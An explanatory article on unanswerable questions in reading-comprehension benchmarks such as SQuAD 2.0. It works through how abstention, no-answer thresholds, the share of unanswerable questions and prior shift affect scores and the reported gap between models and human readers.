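# Unanswerable questions in reading-comprehension benchmarks and the gap between models and human readers

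## What is a reading-comprehension benchmark, and what is an unanswerable question?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of passages, questions about them and reference answers, together with a rule for scoring responses. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare computer systems with one another and with people who answer the same questions. Some benchmarks include unanswerable questions, which are questions whose answer is not in the passage. The correct response is to abstain, which means responding that the passage gives no answer. Since 2018, several dataset builders have added unanswerable questions to make a benchmark harder and have reported that the gap between the best systems and human readers grew. The reported totals do not show how much of that growth came from the number of unanswerable questions and how much came from their wording or from the way the builders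 scored people.

### The task

Most of this work concerns extractive reading comprehension, in which a system answers a question by copying a stretch of text, called a span, from the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, wrote up to five questions on each paragraph from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions, each with an answer span. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs to create SQuAD 2.0.

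One of those paragraphs comes from the article on the Endangered Species Act. It mentions the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of ...", and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?" would be answerable, and its answer is the span "the hunting of right and gray whales". A crowdworker wrote the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", which is unanswerable because the treaty's name isn't in the passage. The crowdworker marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as a plausible answer, which is a span of the right type that looks like an answer but is wrong.

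A question is unanswerable only relative to its passage. Crowdworkers were instructed to write questions that were impossible to answer from the paragraph alone. The treaty did have a name, but a system that had learned it elsewhere and gave it as the answer would receive no credit.

It is not always clear whether a question is answerable. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, takes a sentence about Union forces meeting a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee and asks which war the battle was part of. The sentence does not name the war, but many American readers know the answer. Davis found no discussion of such questions in the research literature and supposed that dataset builders avoid them because annotators would probably disagree about whether they are answerable.

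### Splits, scores and the human-model gap

Researchers divide a dataset into three splits. A model learns from the training set by adjusting its internal parameters to better match the reference answers. Researchers use the development set to compare versions of the model and choose its settings, and the test set to measure its final score. In SQuAD, whole articles were assigned at random to the training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets, so no test paragraph comes from an article the model saw in training.

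Stanford publishes the first two splits and withholds the test set. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes how teams submit executable code instead of a list of answers, and Stanford runs it on the hidden questions. Each split has its own share of unanswerable questions, written *u* from here on. In SQuAD 1.1, the version before SQuAD 2.0, *u* was zero in all three splits. In SQuAD 2.0, it is about a third in the training set and about half in the other two.

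Two metrics are standard. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of responses identical to a reference answer, once the scoring program has put both in lower case and removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. For one question, precision *P* is the fraction of the response's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall *R* is the fraction of the reference answer's words that also occur in the response, and

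F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a model answers the whaling question with "hunting of gray whales". Without its article, the reference answer has six words, "hunting of right and gray whales". All four words of the response are among them, so *P* = 1, *R* = 4/6 and F1 = 0.8. The exact-match score is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the program takes the best result. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions, usually expressed as a percentage.

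F1 is a blunt instrument for short answers. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, a dataset of questions about CNN news stories, point out that "1996" and "in 1996" are equally correct, though one response scored against the other gets no exact match and only partial F1. (They put the F1 at 0.5; the formula gives 0.67.)

Unanswerable questions have no partial credit. For these questions, the official SQuAD 2.0 scoring program, a copy of which Hugging Face hosts, accepts only the empty string as correct. Under both metrics, abstaining earns 1 and any other response earns 0, including "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the name of the treaty. Abstaining on an answerable question also earns 0. The program also reports separate averages for answerable and unanswerable questions, which show where a system loses points.

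The human score is the result people get on the same questions under the same metric. For the first version of SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to every development and test question. They treated the second answer to each question as the human response and the others as references, which gave a human score of 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set. People fell short of 100 mostly because they chose longer or shorter versions of the same phrase, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The human-model gap is the human score minus the score of the best tested model, in points. In that first paper the best model, a logistic regression, reached 51.0 F1, so the gap was 35.8 points. For SQuAD 1.1, the human score on Stanford's leaderboard is 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1.

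### How a model abstains

An extractive model of this period gave every word in the passage two scores, one as the start of the answer and one as the end. A function called softmax turned each set of scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the model returned the span with the highest product of start and end probability. It always returned a span, however poorly the passage fit the question, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, start scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words give the first word a probability of about 67%, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10.

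In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) changed an existing model, BiDAF, so that the absolute size of its scores would affect the probabilities. They added a bias, a number that the model learns in training, to both lists of scores to represent "no answer". If that number is 5 in the example above, the no-answer option has a start probability of 93% when the words score 2, 1 and 0, and less than 0.1% when they score 12, 11 and 10. The probability of "no answer" is the product of this option's start and end probabilities, and the model abstains when that product exceeds the probability of the best span.

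Google's language model BERT used nearly the same method. *BERT* (2018) describes treating an unanswerable question as one whose answer starts and ends at a special marker in front of the text. The model answers only if the highest-scoring span of actual text outscores that marker by more than a set margin.

The margin is a form of no-answer threshold: the estimated probability of "no answer" above which a model abstains. Researchers choose it on the development set, by searching for the value that gives the highest F1 there. The search in the official program starts from a system that abstains on everything. It then lets the system answer one question at a time, beginning with those it rates least likely to be unanswerable, and keeps a running total. An answerable question adds its F1; answering an unanswerable one takes away the point that abstaining had earned. Here is an invented development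 set of five questions, two of them unanswerable:

| Estimated probability of "no answer" | Does the passage answer it? | F1 if the model answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (abstain on all five) | – | – | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | yes | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | no | 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | no | 0 | 2.3 |

The total peaks at 3.7, so the threshold goes at 0.3 and the model scores 74. The model would have answered the fourth question fairly well, but a threshold that allowed that answer would also allow an answer to the third. With no threshold, the score would be 46.

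All three systems in the SQuAD 2.0 paper used a threshold of this kind. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that it worked slightly better than taking the option the model gave the highest probability. They suggested this might be because the share of unanswerable questions differed between training and testing.

### Why builders wanted such questions by 2018

SQuAD 1.1 guaranteed that every question had an answer in its paragraph. (For 2.6% of the development and test questions, at least one extra crowdworker marked the question as unanswerable, but those questions had reference answers too.) A model could therefore pick the span that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. In the whaling passage, a model that looks for the name of a legal instrument near the date 1937 will find one, and on SQuAD 1.1 such a guess was often right.

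There was good evidence that systems worked this way. Trischler and colleagues tried a crude method that chose the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight. On SQuAD's development set, it found the sentence containing the answer 79.4% of the time. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017), Weissenborn and colleagues reported that FastQA, a deliberately simple system built around matching the context and the expected type of answer, competed with much more complex designs. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each paragraph, and the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. The questions in that experiment still had answers, so it bears on whether models check the text, not on whether they can abstain.

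A team at the University of Wrocław used FastQA in its chatbot for a 2017 competition. *A Talker Ensemble* (2018) reports that the model often gave nonsensical replies when the text was off topic and the guarantee of an answer no longer held. The team tried to fix this by adding a "no answer" marker to the end of every paragraph and training on mismatched pairs of questions and Wikipedia paragraphs. The retrained model rejected 87% of the paragraphs without an answer, but its F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions was only 58, whereas the original FastQA had scored 77 on the test set. At least for a model of that strength, learning to abstain worsened performance on ordinary questions, and the team dropped the feature.

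Systems also had less and less room to improve on SQuAD 1.1. In the first week of January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba scored 82.650 and 82.440 EM, just above the human score of 82.304, and headlines such as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) followed. Their F1 scores were still more than 2.5 points below the human score. No system passed the human F1 score until September 2018, some months after SQuAD 2.0 came out.

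Two earlier datasets contained unanswerable questions. For one of them, NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues showed one group of crowdworkers only the headline and summary points of a news story and asked them what they would like to know. A second group read the whole article and either highlighted an answer or marked that there was none. This is close to how people ask questions in life, and it naturally produced some questions the article didn't answer. Crowdworkers agreed that 9.5% of the 119,633 questions had no answer. Trischler and colleagues left these out of all their experiments. They reported a human-model gap of 19.8 F1 points, against 9.8 on SQuAD with the same human testers. Abstention played no part in that gap, so a benchmark can have a wide gap even when *u* is zero. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang objected to NewsQA as a source of unanswerable questions because 9.5% was too small a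 yield to scale up and some of those questions had answers after all.

Levy and colleagues generated unanswerable questions automatically. They wanted a system that fills in facts about an entity, such as a person's spouse, by answering questions from single sentences, and most sentences about a person do not mention a spouse. So they paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence stating that Merkel is a German politician and Chancellor. The method produced over two million unanswerable examples, and such examples made up half of each training and test set. Most were easy to reject because the sentence contained no plausible answer, so a model did not need to understand the relation in question. This was true of 26 (65%) in a sample of 40, while the other 14 sentences contained a wrong answer of the right type. The system wrongly answered two of the 14 and one of the 26, which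 suggests that the 14 were harder, but the counts are too small to measure the difference.

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had people write the unanswerable questions. Each question had to be about the topic of its paragraph, since otherwise a simple count of the words they shared could identify it as unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible but wrong answer. The best model they tested scored 23.2 F1 points lower than people.

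## How does the share of unanswerable questions enter the score and the gap?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. A benchmark's F1 is an average over all its questions, so each group of questions counts in proportion to its size. Let *A* be a system's average F1 on the answerable questions alone and *N* its average on the unanswerable ones, both as percentages. If a fraction *u* of the questions is unanswerable, the overall score *S* is

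*S* = (1 − *u*)*A* + *uN*.

Abstaining is the only response that earns credit on an unanswerable question, so *N* is the percentage of those questions on which the system abstains. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) defines *A* as the fraction of answerable questions that the system answers, times the average F1 of those answers. A system that answers 90% of the answerable questions with an average F1 of 80 has an *A* of 72.

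Chan, Möller and colleagues published the scoring program's full output for a model built on RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, and the results fit the formula. On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, *A* was 84.03 over 5,928 questions and *N* was 81.80 over 5,945. Their average, weighted by those counts, is 82.91, which matches the overall F1 in the output.

A smaller model, listed in Microsoft's *deepset-minilm-uncased-squad2*, scored 85.10 on the same answerable questions and 73.91 on the unanswerable ones, or 79.50 overall. It is 1.1 points better than the RoBERTa model on answerable questions and 7.9 points worse on unanswerable ones. At SQuAD 2.0's share of about one half, the RoBERTa model leads by 3.4 points. With the same responses, the RoBERTa model would fall behind if fewer than about 12% of the questions were unanswerable. The share can therefore change which system ranks best, and the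 human-model gap is measured against that system.

### When a higher share widens the gap

The human score obeys the same formula. Subtracting the model's score from it gives

gap = (1 − *u*) × (gap on answerable questions) + *u* × (gap on unanswerable questions).

As *u* rises, the overall gap moves in a straight line from the gap on answerable questions towards the gap on unanswerable ones. Raising *u* therefore widens the overall gap only if people lead models by more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Models can do badly on unanswerable questions without this being true, because people may do badly on them too.

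Three invented models each score 80 on the answerable questions. People score 90 on those questions and 88 on the unanswerable ones.

| Model's *N* | Gap on answerable | Gap on unanswerable | Overall gap at *u* = 0.1 | Overall gap at *u* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 28 | 11.8 | 19.0 |
| 78 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 84 | 10 | 4 | 9.4 | 7.0 |

For the model with an *N* of 60, the gap grows by 7.2 points, although neither the model nor the people got better or worse at either task. For the model with an *N* of 78, the human score and the model's score both fall by 0.8 points. The benchmark is harder in that sense, but the gap does not change. The last model's score rises from 80.4 to 82 as the share of unanswerable questions goes up.

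The formula treats *A* and *N* as fixed, but that assumption fails when *u* rises from 0 to any positive share. On a benchmark without unanswerable questions, a system never has to abstain. Once some are included, it will also abstain on a few questions that it could have answered, which lowers *A*. Unanswerable questions can therefore widen the gap on the answerable questions as well.

### The always-abstain baseline

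The always-abstain baseline is a program that abstains on every question without reading anything. Its *A* is 0 and its *N* is 100, so it scores 100*u*. That is 0 on SQuAD 1.1 and 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, where 4,332 of 8,862 questions are unanswerable.

The baseline rises with *u* while a perfect score stays at 100, so systems that beat the baseline can differ by at most 100(1 − *u*) points, or about 51 on SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed out that their best model, at 66.3 F1, was closer to the baseline than to the human score of 89.5; it had covered 43% of the distance between the two.

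Answering every question is a poor strategy when this many are unanswerable. The same type of model scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1. If it did equally well on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 but never abstained, it would score 43.9 overall, five points below a program that abstains on every question.

A builder can widen the gap only so far by raising *u*, because this also raises the score any model can get by abstaining on every question. At very high shares, that leaves hardly any room for a gap. In the invented example, people lead this baseline by 39 points when half the questions are unanswerable and by 8.4 points when 80% are, but they trail it by 1.8 points at 90%.

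When very few questions are unanswerable, abstention hardly affects the score. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses among given options instead of copying a span, and only 382 of the 10,027 items (3.8%) in the paper's test set were unanswerable. Moving the abstention threshold from a quarter to three quarters of the way between indifference and certainty changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points and did not change the models' ranking. The threshold had a much larger effect on the rate of unwarranted answers.

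Some evaluators use measures that leave out *u*. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two groups, which corresponds to 2*AN*/(*A* + *N*). This mean is 0 for a system that always abstains. Other benchmarks score matched pairs of questions, one answerable and one not, and give credit only if the system handles both correctly.

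### Why the best threshold depends on the share

*A* and *N* both depend on the no-answer threshold. Lowering it makes a model abstain on more questions, which raises *N* when the questions are unanswerable and lowers *A* when they are answerable.

In current language models, the wording of the prompt can have the same effect as a threshold. Sinha and McDonald tested 13 models on RadQA, a dataset in which 154 of the 614 test questions have no answer in the radiology report. When they added an unanswerable example to a prompt that had two answerable ones, the models together declined 272 more answerable questions. Three quarters of the withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 0.5. The models also gave 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions. By these figures, F1 on answerable questions (*A*) fell by about 2.6 points and F1 on unanswerable questions (*N*) rose by about 2.7. Average F1 dropped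 by 1.3 points because only a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. If half had been, the two changes would have roughly cancelled out and average F1 would have barely changed.

Training can make a model abstain much more often. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, some of which concerned features added after the supplied documents were written. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

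Whether such an exchange raises the overall score depends on *u*. Suppose a model has the following scores at four thresholds. The last four columns give its overall score at different values of *u*, with the best score for each value in bold.

| Threshold | *A* | *N* | *u* = 0.1 | *u* = 1/3 | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84 | 50 | **80.6** | 72.7 | 67.0 | 56.8 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 65 | 78.5 | **75.0** | 72.5 | 68.0 |
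| 0.3 | 70 | 80 | 71.0 | 73.3 | **75.0** | 78.0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 92 | 54.2 | 64.0 | 71.0 | **83.6** |

Going from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers *A* by 10 points and raises *N* by 15 points. This is worthwhile if 15*u* is greater than 10(1 − *u*), or when more than 40% of the questions are unanswerable.

Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at 0.5 because a third of the training questions are unanswerable, then tests the model on a set where half are unanswerable. The model scores 72.5, but could have scored 75 with a better threshold. The people in the earlier example score 89 at that share, so the gap is 16.5 points. The researcher could remove 2.5 of those points by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

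### Prior shift

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, 40% of the questions to which it assigns a 40% chance of "no answer" are unanswerable. In a group of ten such questions from training data where *u* is one third, four are unanswerable and six are answerable. If the number of unanswerable questions of every sort doubles, *u* rises to one half. The group then has eight unanswerable and six answerable questions, so 57% are unanswerable. The model's estimate is still 40%, and with a threshold of 0.5 it keeps answering when it would do better to abstain.

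Statisticians call this prior shift, or label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in how common the classes are while the examples within each class stay as they were, and corrects for it with Bayes' theorem. If *u* is the old share and *u*′ the new one,

new odds of "no answer" = old odds × [*u*′/(1 − *u*′)] ÷ [*u*/(1 − *u*)].

Raising the share of unanswerable questions from a third to a half doubles the odds that a question is unanswerable. An estimate of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, therefore becomes odds of 4 to 3, or the 57% in the example.

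Moving the threshold has the same effect. If *p* is the corrected probability of "no answer", abstaining gives an average score of *p*. Answering gives an average of (1 − *p*)*f*, where *f* is the F1 the model can expect if the question does have an answer. Abstaining is therefore better when *p* exceeds *f*/(1 + *f*), which is 0.46 for *f* = 0.85. If one third of the training questions and half of the test questions are unanswerable, the equivalent threshold on the model's uncorrected probability is 0.30.

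Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, reported this problem on SQuAD 2.0, where the default threshold of 0.5 suited the training set but not the test set because the two have different shares of unanswerable questions. When they made their model abstain more readily, *A* fell, *N* rose and overall F1 improved slightly. They chose a threshold of 0.7, on a scale where higher values mean more abstention. If that scale is the reverse of the one used here, the model abstained when the probability of "no answer" exceeded 0.3. Its F1 on answerable questions was about 85 when it did not have to decide whether to abstain, so the calculation above gives almost exactly the same threshold. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the probabilities of neural networks are often poorly calibrated even before the shares change.

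Prior shift can do substantial damage. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on data in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the class shares moved away from those in the development data, and decision thresholds tuned on that data did not carry over. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from the development result by up to 18 points.

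Milder shifts seem to matter less. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled five text datasets to change the class shares and concluded that the shift mattered less than the existing calibration error of the decision models they tested. The rise in SQuAD 2.0's share of unanswerable questions from a third to a half is mild compared with the shifts in the medical experiments.

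Searching for the best threshold on a development set, as SQuAD 2.0 teams do, is safe only if that set has the same share of unanswerable questions as the test set. A threshold chosen at one share may not be the best at another. The risk is small for SQuAD 2.0, whose development and test shares are 50.1% and 48.9%. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) found that correcting the probabilities tended to help several methods of abstaining, with the exception of one that searched for its thresholds on a validation set. Where the test share is unknown, researchers can estimate it from unlabelled data, the subject of *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026).

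The other option is to retrain the model at the new share of unanswerable questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) examines when this is worthwhile. Retraining may also change what the model learns, which the formulas in this section don't capture.

### Three ways to change the share

Under prior shift, the questions within each group stay the same. Whether that holds for a benchmark depends on how its builders change *u*.

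Adding unanswerable questions doesn't change the answerable ones, so *A* changes only if someone retrains the model or resets its threshold. *N* can change a good deal, because the new questions may be of a different kind. If a model scores 80 on 200 unanswerable questions and 40 on another 200, adding the second batch lowers *N* from 80 to 60. Any wider gap that results is due partly to the larger share of unanswerable questions and partly to the new questions being harder.

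Removing answerable questions doesn't change *N* at a given threshold, but *A* is then measured on a different set of questions, which may be easier or harder unless the builders remove questions at random. Rajpurkar and colleagues added unanswerable questions and also removed answerable ones. They kept all 442 articles in the training set, although only 285 had unanswerable questions. In the development and test sets, they dropped every article without unanswerable questions (13 of 48 and 18 of 46, respectively). Had they kept those articles, about 36% of the development questions and 31% of the test questions would have been unanswerable, close to the training set's 33%. The mismatch between the training and test shares comes largely from dropping those articles. This also cut the number of answerable test questions from 9,533 to 4,530, so SQuAD 1.1 scores and *A* on SQuAD 2.0 are measured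 on different sets of questions.

The third method reweights existing results without changing any question or response. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that accuracies measured at different class shares are generally not comparable. To estimate accuracy at a new share, they multiply each result by the ratio of its class's new share to its old one. For a reading-comprehension benchmark, this means putting a new *u* into the weighted average. The RoBERTa model, for example, would score 83.6 if a fifth of the questions were unanswerable.

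Of the three methods, reweighting best isolates the effect of the share, but simple reweighting keeps the old threshold. In the table of thresholds, it would give 68 at *u* = 0.8 for a model whose threshold was set at *u* = 0.5, while resetting the threshold would give 83.6. Flores and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting the model's probabilities for the new share before computing accuracy. Their method requires the model's probability for each question.

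Simple reweighting requires only *A* and *N*, but many publications leave these out. Sinha and McDonald note that earlier RadQA results include only overall EM and F1. An overall score of 70 at *u* = 0.5 could come from an *A* of 80 and an *N* of 60, or the other way round, and the two systems' scores would move in opposite directions as the share rose. Reweighting the gap between humans and models also requires *A* and *N* for the human readers.

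## How far did SQuAD 2.0 widen the gap?

The gap between people and the best tested model grew from 5.4 F1 points on SQuAD 1.1 to 23.2 on SQuAD 2.0, because the model's score dropped sharply while the human score barely changed. The share of unanswerable test questions rose from zero to 49%, but the articles, the training data and the method of scoring people also changed, so the growth can't be attributed to the unanswerable questions alone.

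### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers through the Daemo platform and gave each of them a whole SQuAD 1.1 article. For every paragraph, the worker wrote up to five new questions that could not be answered from the paragraph. Workers saw the existing questions as inspiration, so that the new ones would resemble them. One example in the instructions starts from a question about what decentralization is according to the United Nations Development Programme. Replacing the organisation with "the local government" makes the question unanswerable, although the paragraph mentions local government and contains what looks like a definition.

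Workers earned $10.50 an hour, and the recommended pace was seven minutes per paragraph, so an article of 25 paragraphs would take about three hours. Some workers quit early. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the questions of anyone who had written 25 or fewer on an article, since many of these workers had apparently misunderstood the task. They applied the same filter to the old answerable questions. They called the dataset SQuADRUN in the conference version of the paper but soon renamed it SQuAD 2.0.

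| Split | Questions | Unanswerable | Share | Answerable, 1.1 → 2.0 | Articles, 1.1 → 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33.4% | 87,599 → 86,821 | 442 → 442 |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50.1% | 10,570 → 5,928 | 48 → 35 |
| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 48.9% | 9,533 → 4,530 | 46 → 28 |

Unanswerable questions make up a larger share of the development and test sets than of the training set, mainly because only the development and test sets lost articles. The training set kept all its articles but lost 778 answerable questions, presumably to the worker filter.

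### The scores of models and people

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three models. BNA is the version of BiDAF to which Levy and colleagues had added a no-answer option. DocQA, a 2017 model by Clark and Gardner, also has self-attention, a mechanism that relates each word of the passage to the others. DocQA + ELMo adds word representations that depend on the surrounding sentence. These are the F1 scores on the two test sets:

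| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Change | Gap on 1.1 | Gap on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNA | 77.3 | 62.1 | −15.2 | 13.9 | 27.4 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 | −18.7 | 10.2 | 27.2 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | −19.5 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 | −1.7 | – | – |

SQuAD 2.0 widened the gap between the best model and human readers by 17.8 points. The model's score fell by 19.5 points and the human score by 1.7.

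The split is different for exact match (EM), where the gap grew by 19.8 points, from 3.7 to 23.5. The model's score fell by 15.2 points, from 78.6 to 63.4, while the human score rose by 4.6, from 82.3 to 86.9. The human rise accounts for nearly a quarter of the growth. It happened partly because correct abstentions get full marks, whereas correct answers copied from the text often don't match exactly. The new way of combining several people's answers probably raised the human score too.

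Faulty questions may explain the small fall in the human F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable development questions and found that 7% had an answer. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) reports a rate of 10.9% among 230 questions. Anyone who answers such a question correctly scores 0 on it. If the 7% rate holds for the test set, a reader who answered every such question correctly would lose 3.4 points, twice the fall in the human score.

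The models that scored higher on SQuAD 1.1 lost more points on SQuAD 2.0. This is partly because only half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are answerable, so a lead on those questions adds half as much to the overall score. DocQA + ELMo led BNA by 8.5 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by 4.2 on SQuAD 2.0.

In *When to Fold'em*, Ho, Zhou and He (2021) trained BiDAF four times on each dataset. Their best F1 scores were 76.3 on SQuAD 1.1 and 61.2 on SQuAD 2.0, a drop of 15.1 points, which is almost the same as BNA's. Scores depended heavily on the settings, and the worst F1 on SQuAD 1.1 was only 50.2.

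Part of the reported gap probably came from how the model was tuned. Yatskar trained another implementation of the DocQA + ELMo design and scored 70.5 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, where Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 67.6. Yatskar thought better settings were the likely reason. The higher score would have reduced the development gap from 21.4 points to 18.5.

The choice of model mattered even more. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, list the system SLQA+, which scored 87.0 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, 1.2 points above DocQA + ELMo. By late August 2018 it had scored 74.4 on SQuAD 2.0, 8.1 points above DocQA + ELMo. The gap between model and human readers grew by 10.9 points when measured with SLQA+, from 4.2 to 15.1, compared with 17.8 points when measured with DocQA + ELMo.

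### Where the best model lost its points

Rajpurkar and colleagues reported only overall scores, but these put a limit on how badly DocQA + ELMo can have done on the unanswerable questions. Suppose it did no better on the answerable questions than on SQuAD 1.1, so that *A* was at most 85.8. Answerable questions are 51.1% of the test set and can then have contributed at most 43.9 points to the total of 66.3. The other 22.4 points must have come from unanswerable questions, which are 48.9% of the set:

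*N* ≥ (66.3 − 0.511 × 85.8) / 0.489 ≈ 46.

The model therefore abstained on at least about 46% of the unanswerable questions. This figure is calculated rather than published, and the true one is probably a good deal higher, because a model that can abstain will also abstain on questions it could have answered.

In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on three later language models. They trained each model once on SQuAD 1.1 and once on SQuAD 2.0, then tested both versions on the same answerable questions. They also tested the SQuAD 2.0 versions with the option to abstain switched off.

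| Model | Trained on 1.1 | Trained on 2.0 | Trained on 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 | 78.4 | 88.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |

Training on unanswerable questions lowered BERT's F1 on answerable ones by 10 points because the model often abstained from questions it could still answer. When it was not allowed to abstain, its F1 was as high as before.

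Adding unanswerable questions could lower weaker models' scores on the answerable ones even more. Hu and colleagues sorted a 2018 model's development-set responses into five groups, which is enough to work out *A* and *N*. In its basic form with ELMo, the model scored 71.9 F1 overall. It correctly abstained on 38.3% of all questions and answered another 11.8% that were unanswerable, so *N* was 76. It also abstained on answerable questions that made up 12.8% of the total, or about a quarter of all the answerable ones. That brought *A* down to 67, which was lower than *N* and 19 points below the 86.2 the model scored on the answerable questions when it had to answer them all.

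The U-Net model of Sun and colleagues showed a similar pattern. With the default threshold, it scored roughly the same on answerable and unanswerable questions. Its best overall F1 was 74.0, so both scores must have been about 74 or lower. When the model never abstained, it scored about 85 on the answerable questions.

For DocQA + ELMo itself, the nearest published figure comes from Hu and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.5, the model made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 70.6% of the development questions. Each of the wrong choices, 29.4% of the total, scores 0. The model lost 32.4 points in all on that set. If its tuned threshold produced about as many wrong choices, they account for all but three of those points. (This doesn't mean that it had almost stopped picking wrong spans. Some of the answerable questions on which it abstained are ones it would have got wrong anyway.)

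### Why the totals do not settle the effect of the share

The effect of changing the share of unanswerable questions on the gap depends on how the model's errors were divided between answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose people did as well on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 as on SQuAD 1.1, with an F1 of 91.2. Their overall score of 89.5 then implies 87.7 on the unanswerable questions. The next table combines these human scores with three possible values of *A* for DocQA + ELMo: no loss from abstaining, a loss of 10 points like BERT's, and a loss of 19 points like that of Hu and colleagues' reader. All three fit the published total of 66.3. In the last column, the responses are the same but only a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. Apart from *A*, the values are rounded to whole points.

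| Model's *A* | Implied *N* | Gap on answerable | Gap on unanswerable | Overall gap at *u* = 0.49 | Overall gap at *u* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.8 | 46 | 5 | 42 | 23 | 13 |
| 75.8 | 56 | 15 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| 66.9 | 66 | 24 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

In the first row, the gap is almost entirely on the unanswerable questions, and cutting their share to a fifth would shrink it by 10 points. In the last row, people lead by about the same amount on answerable and unanswerable questions, so changing the share would barely affect the gap if the threshold stayed the same. But a researcher would change the threshold, because at a share of one fifth that model would score higher by answering every question, and the gap would then be 22 points. The later evidence on abstention makes the first row the least likely of the three, but we cannot rule it out from the totals alone.

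### What else changed between the two datasets

Dropping articles changed the set of answerable test questions. If the remaining ones were harder, the model's score would have fallen even without any unanswerable questions. Development-set scores show little sign of this. Sun and colleagues' model scored just under 86 F1 on the full SQuAD 1.1 set and 85.1 on the answerable questions left in SQuAD 2.0. It did not have to decide whether to abstain in either case. Outside researchers cannot repeat this check on the hidden test set.

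The worker filter removed fewer than 1% of the answerable training questions. Its effect on the other two splits was probably also small, but it is harder to isolate because whole articles were removed at the same time.

The models also learned from different data. Training on unanswerable questions could have made them worse at finding answers, but the forced-answer results of Tran and colleagues suggest that it did not, at least for stronger models. Sun and colleagues found that training their model to judge answerability as well as find spans lowered its F1 on answerable questions only slightly, from 85.1 to 84.8.

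The two model scores also come from different systems. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested models on SQuAD 2.0 but took the SQuAD 1.1 figures from earlier reports on "analogous model architectures". The benchmark's website, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, credits the strongest of the models they tested on SQuAD 2.0 to the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, "modified by Stanford". Some difference between the systems was unavoidable because SQuAD 1.1 did not require models to abstain.

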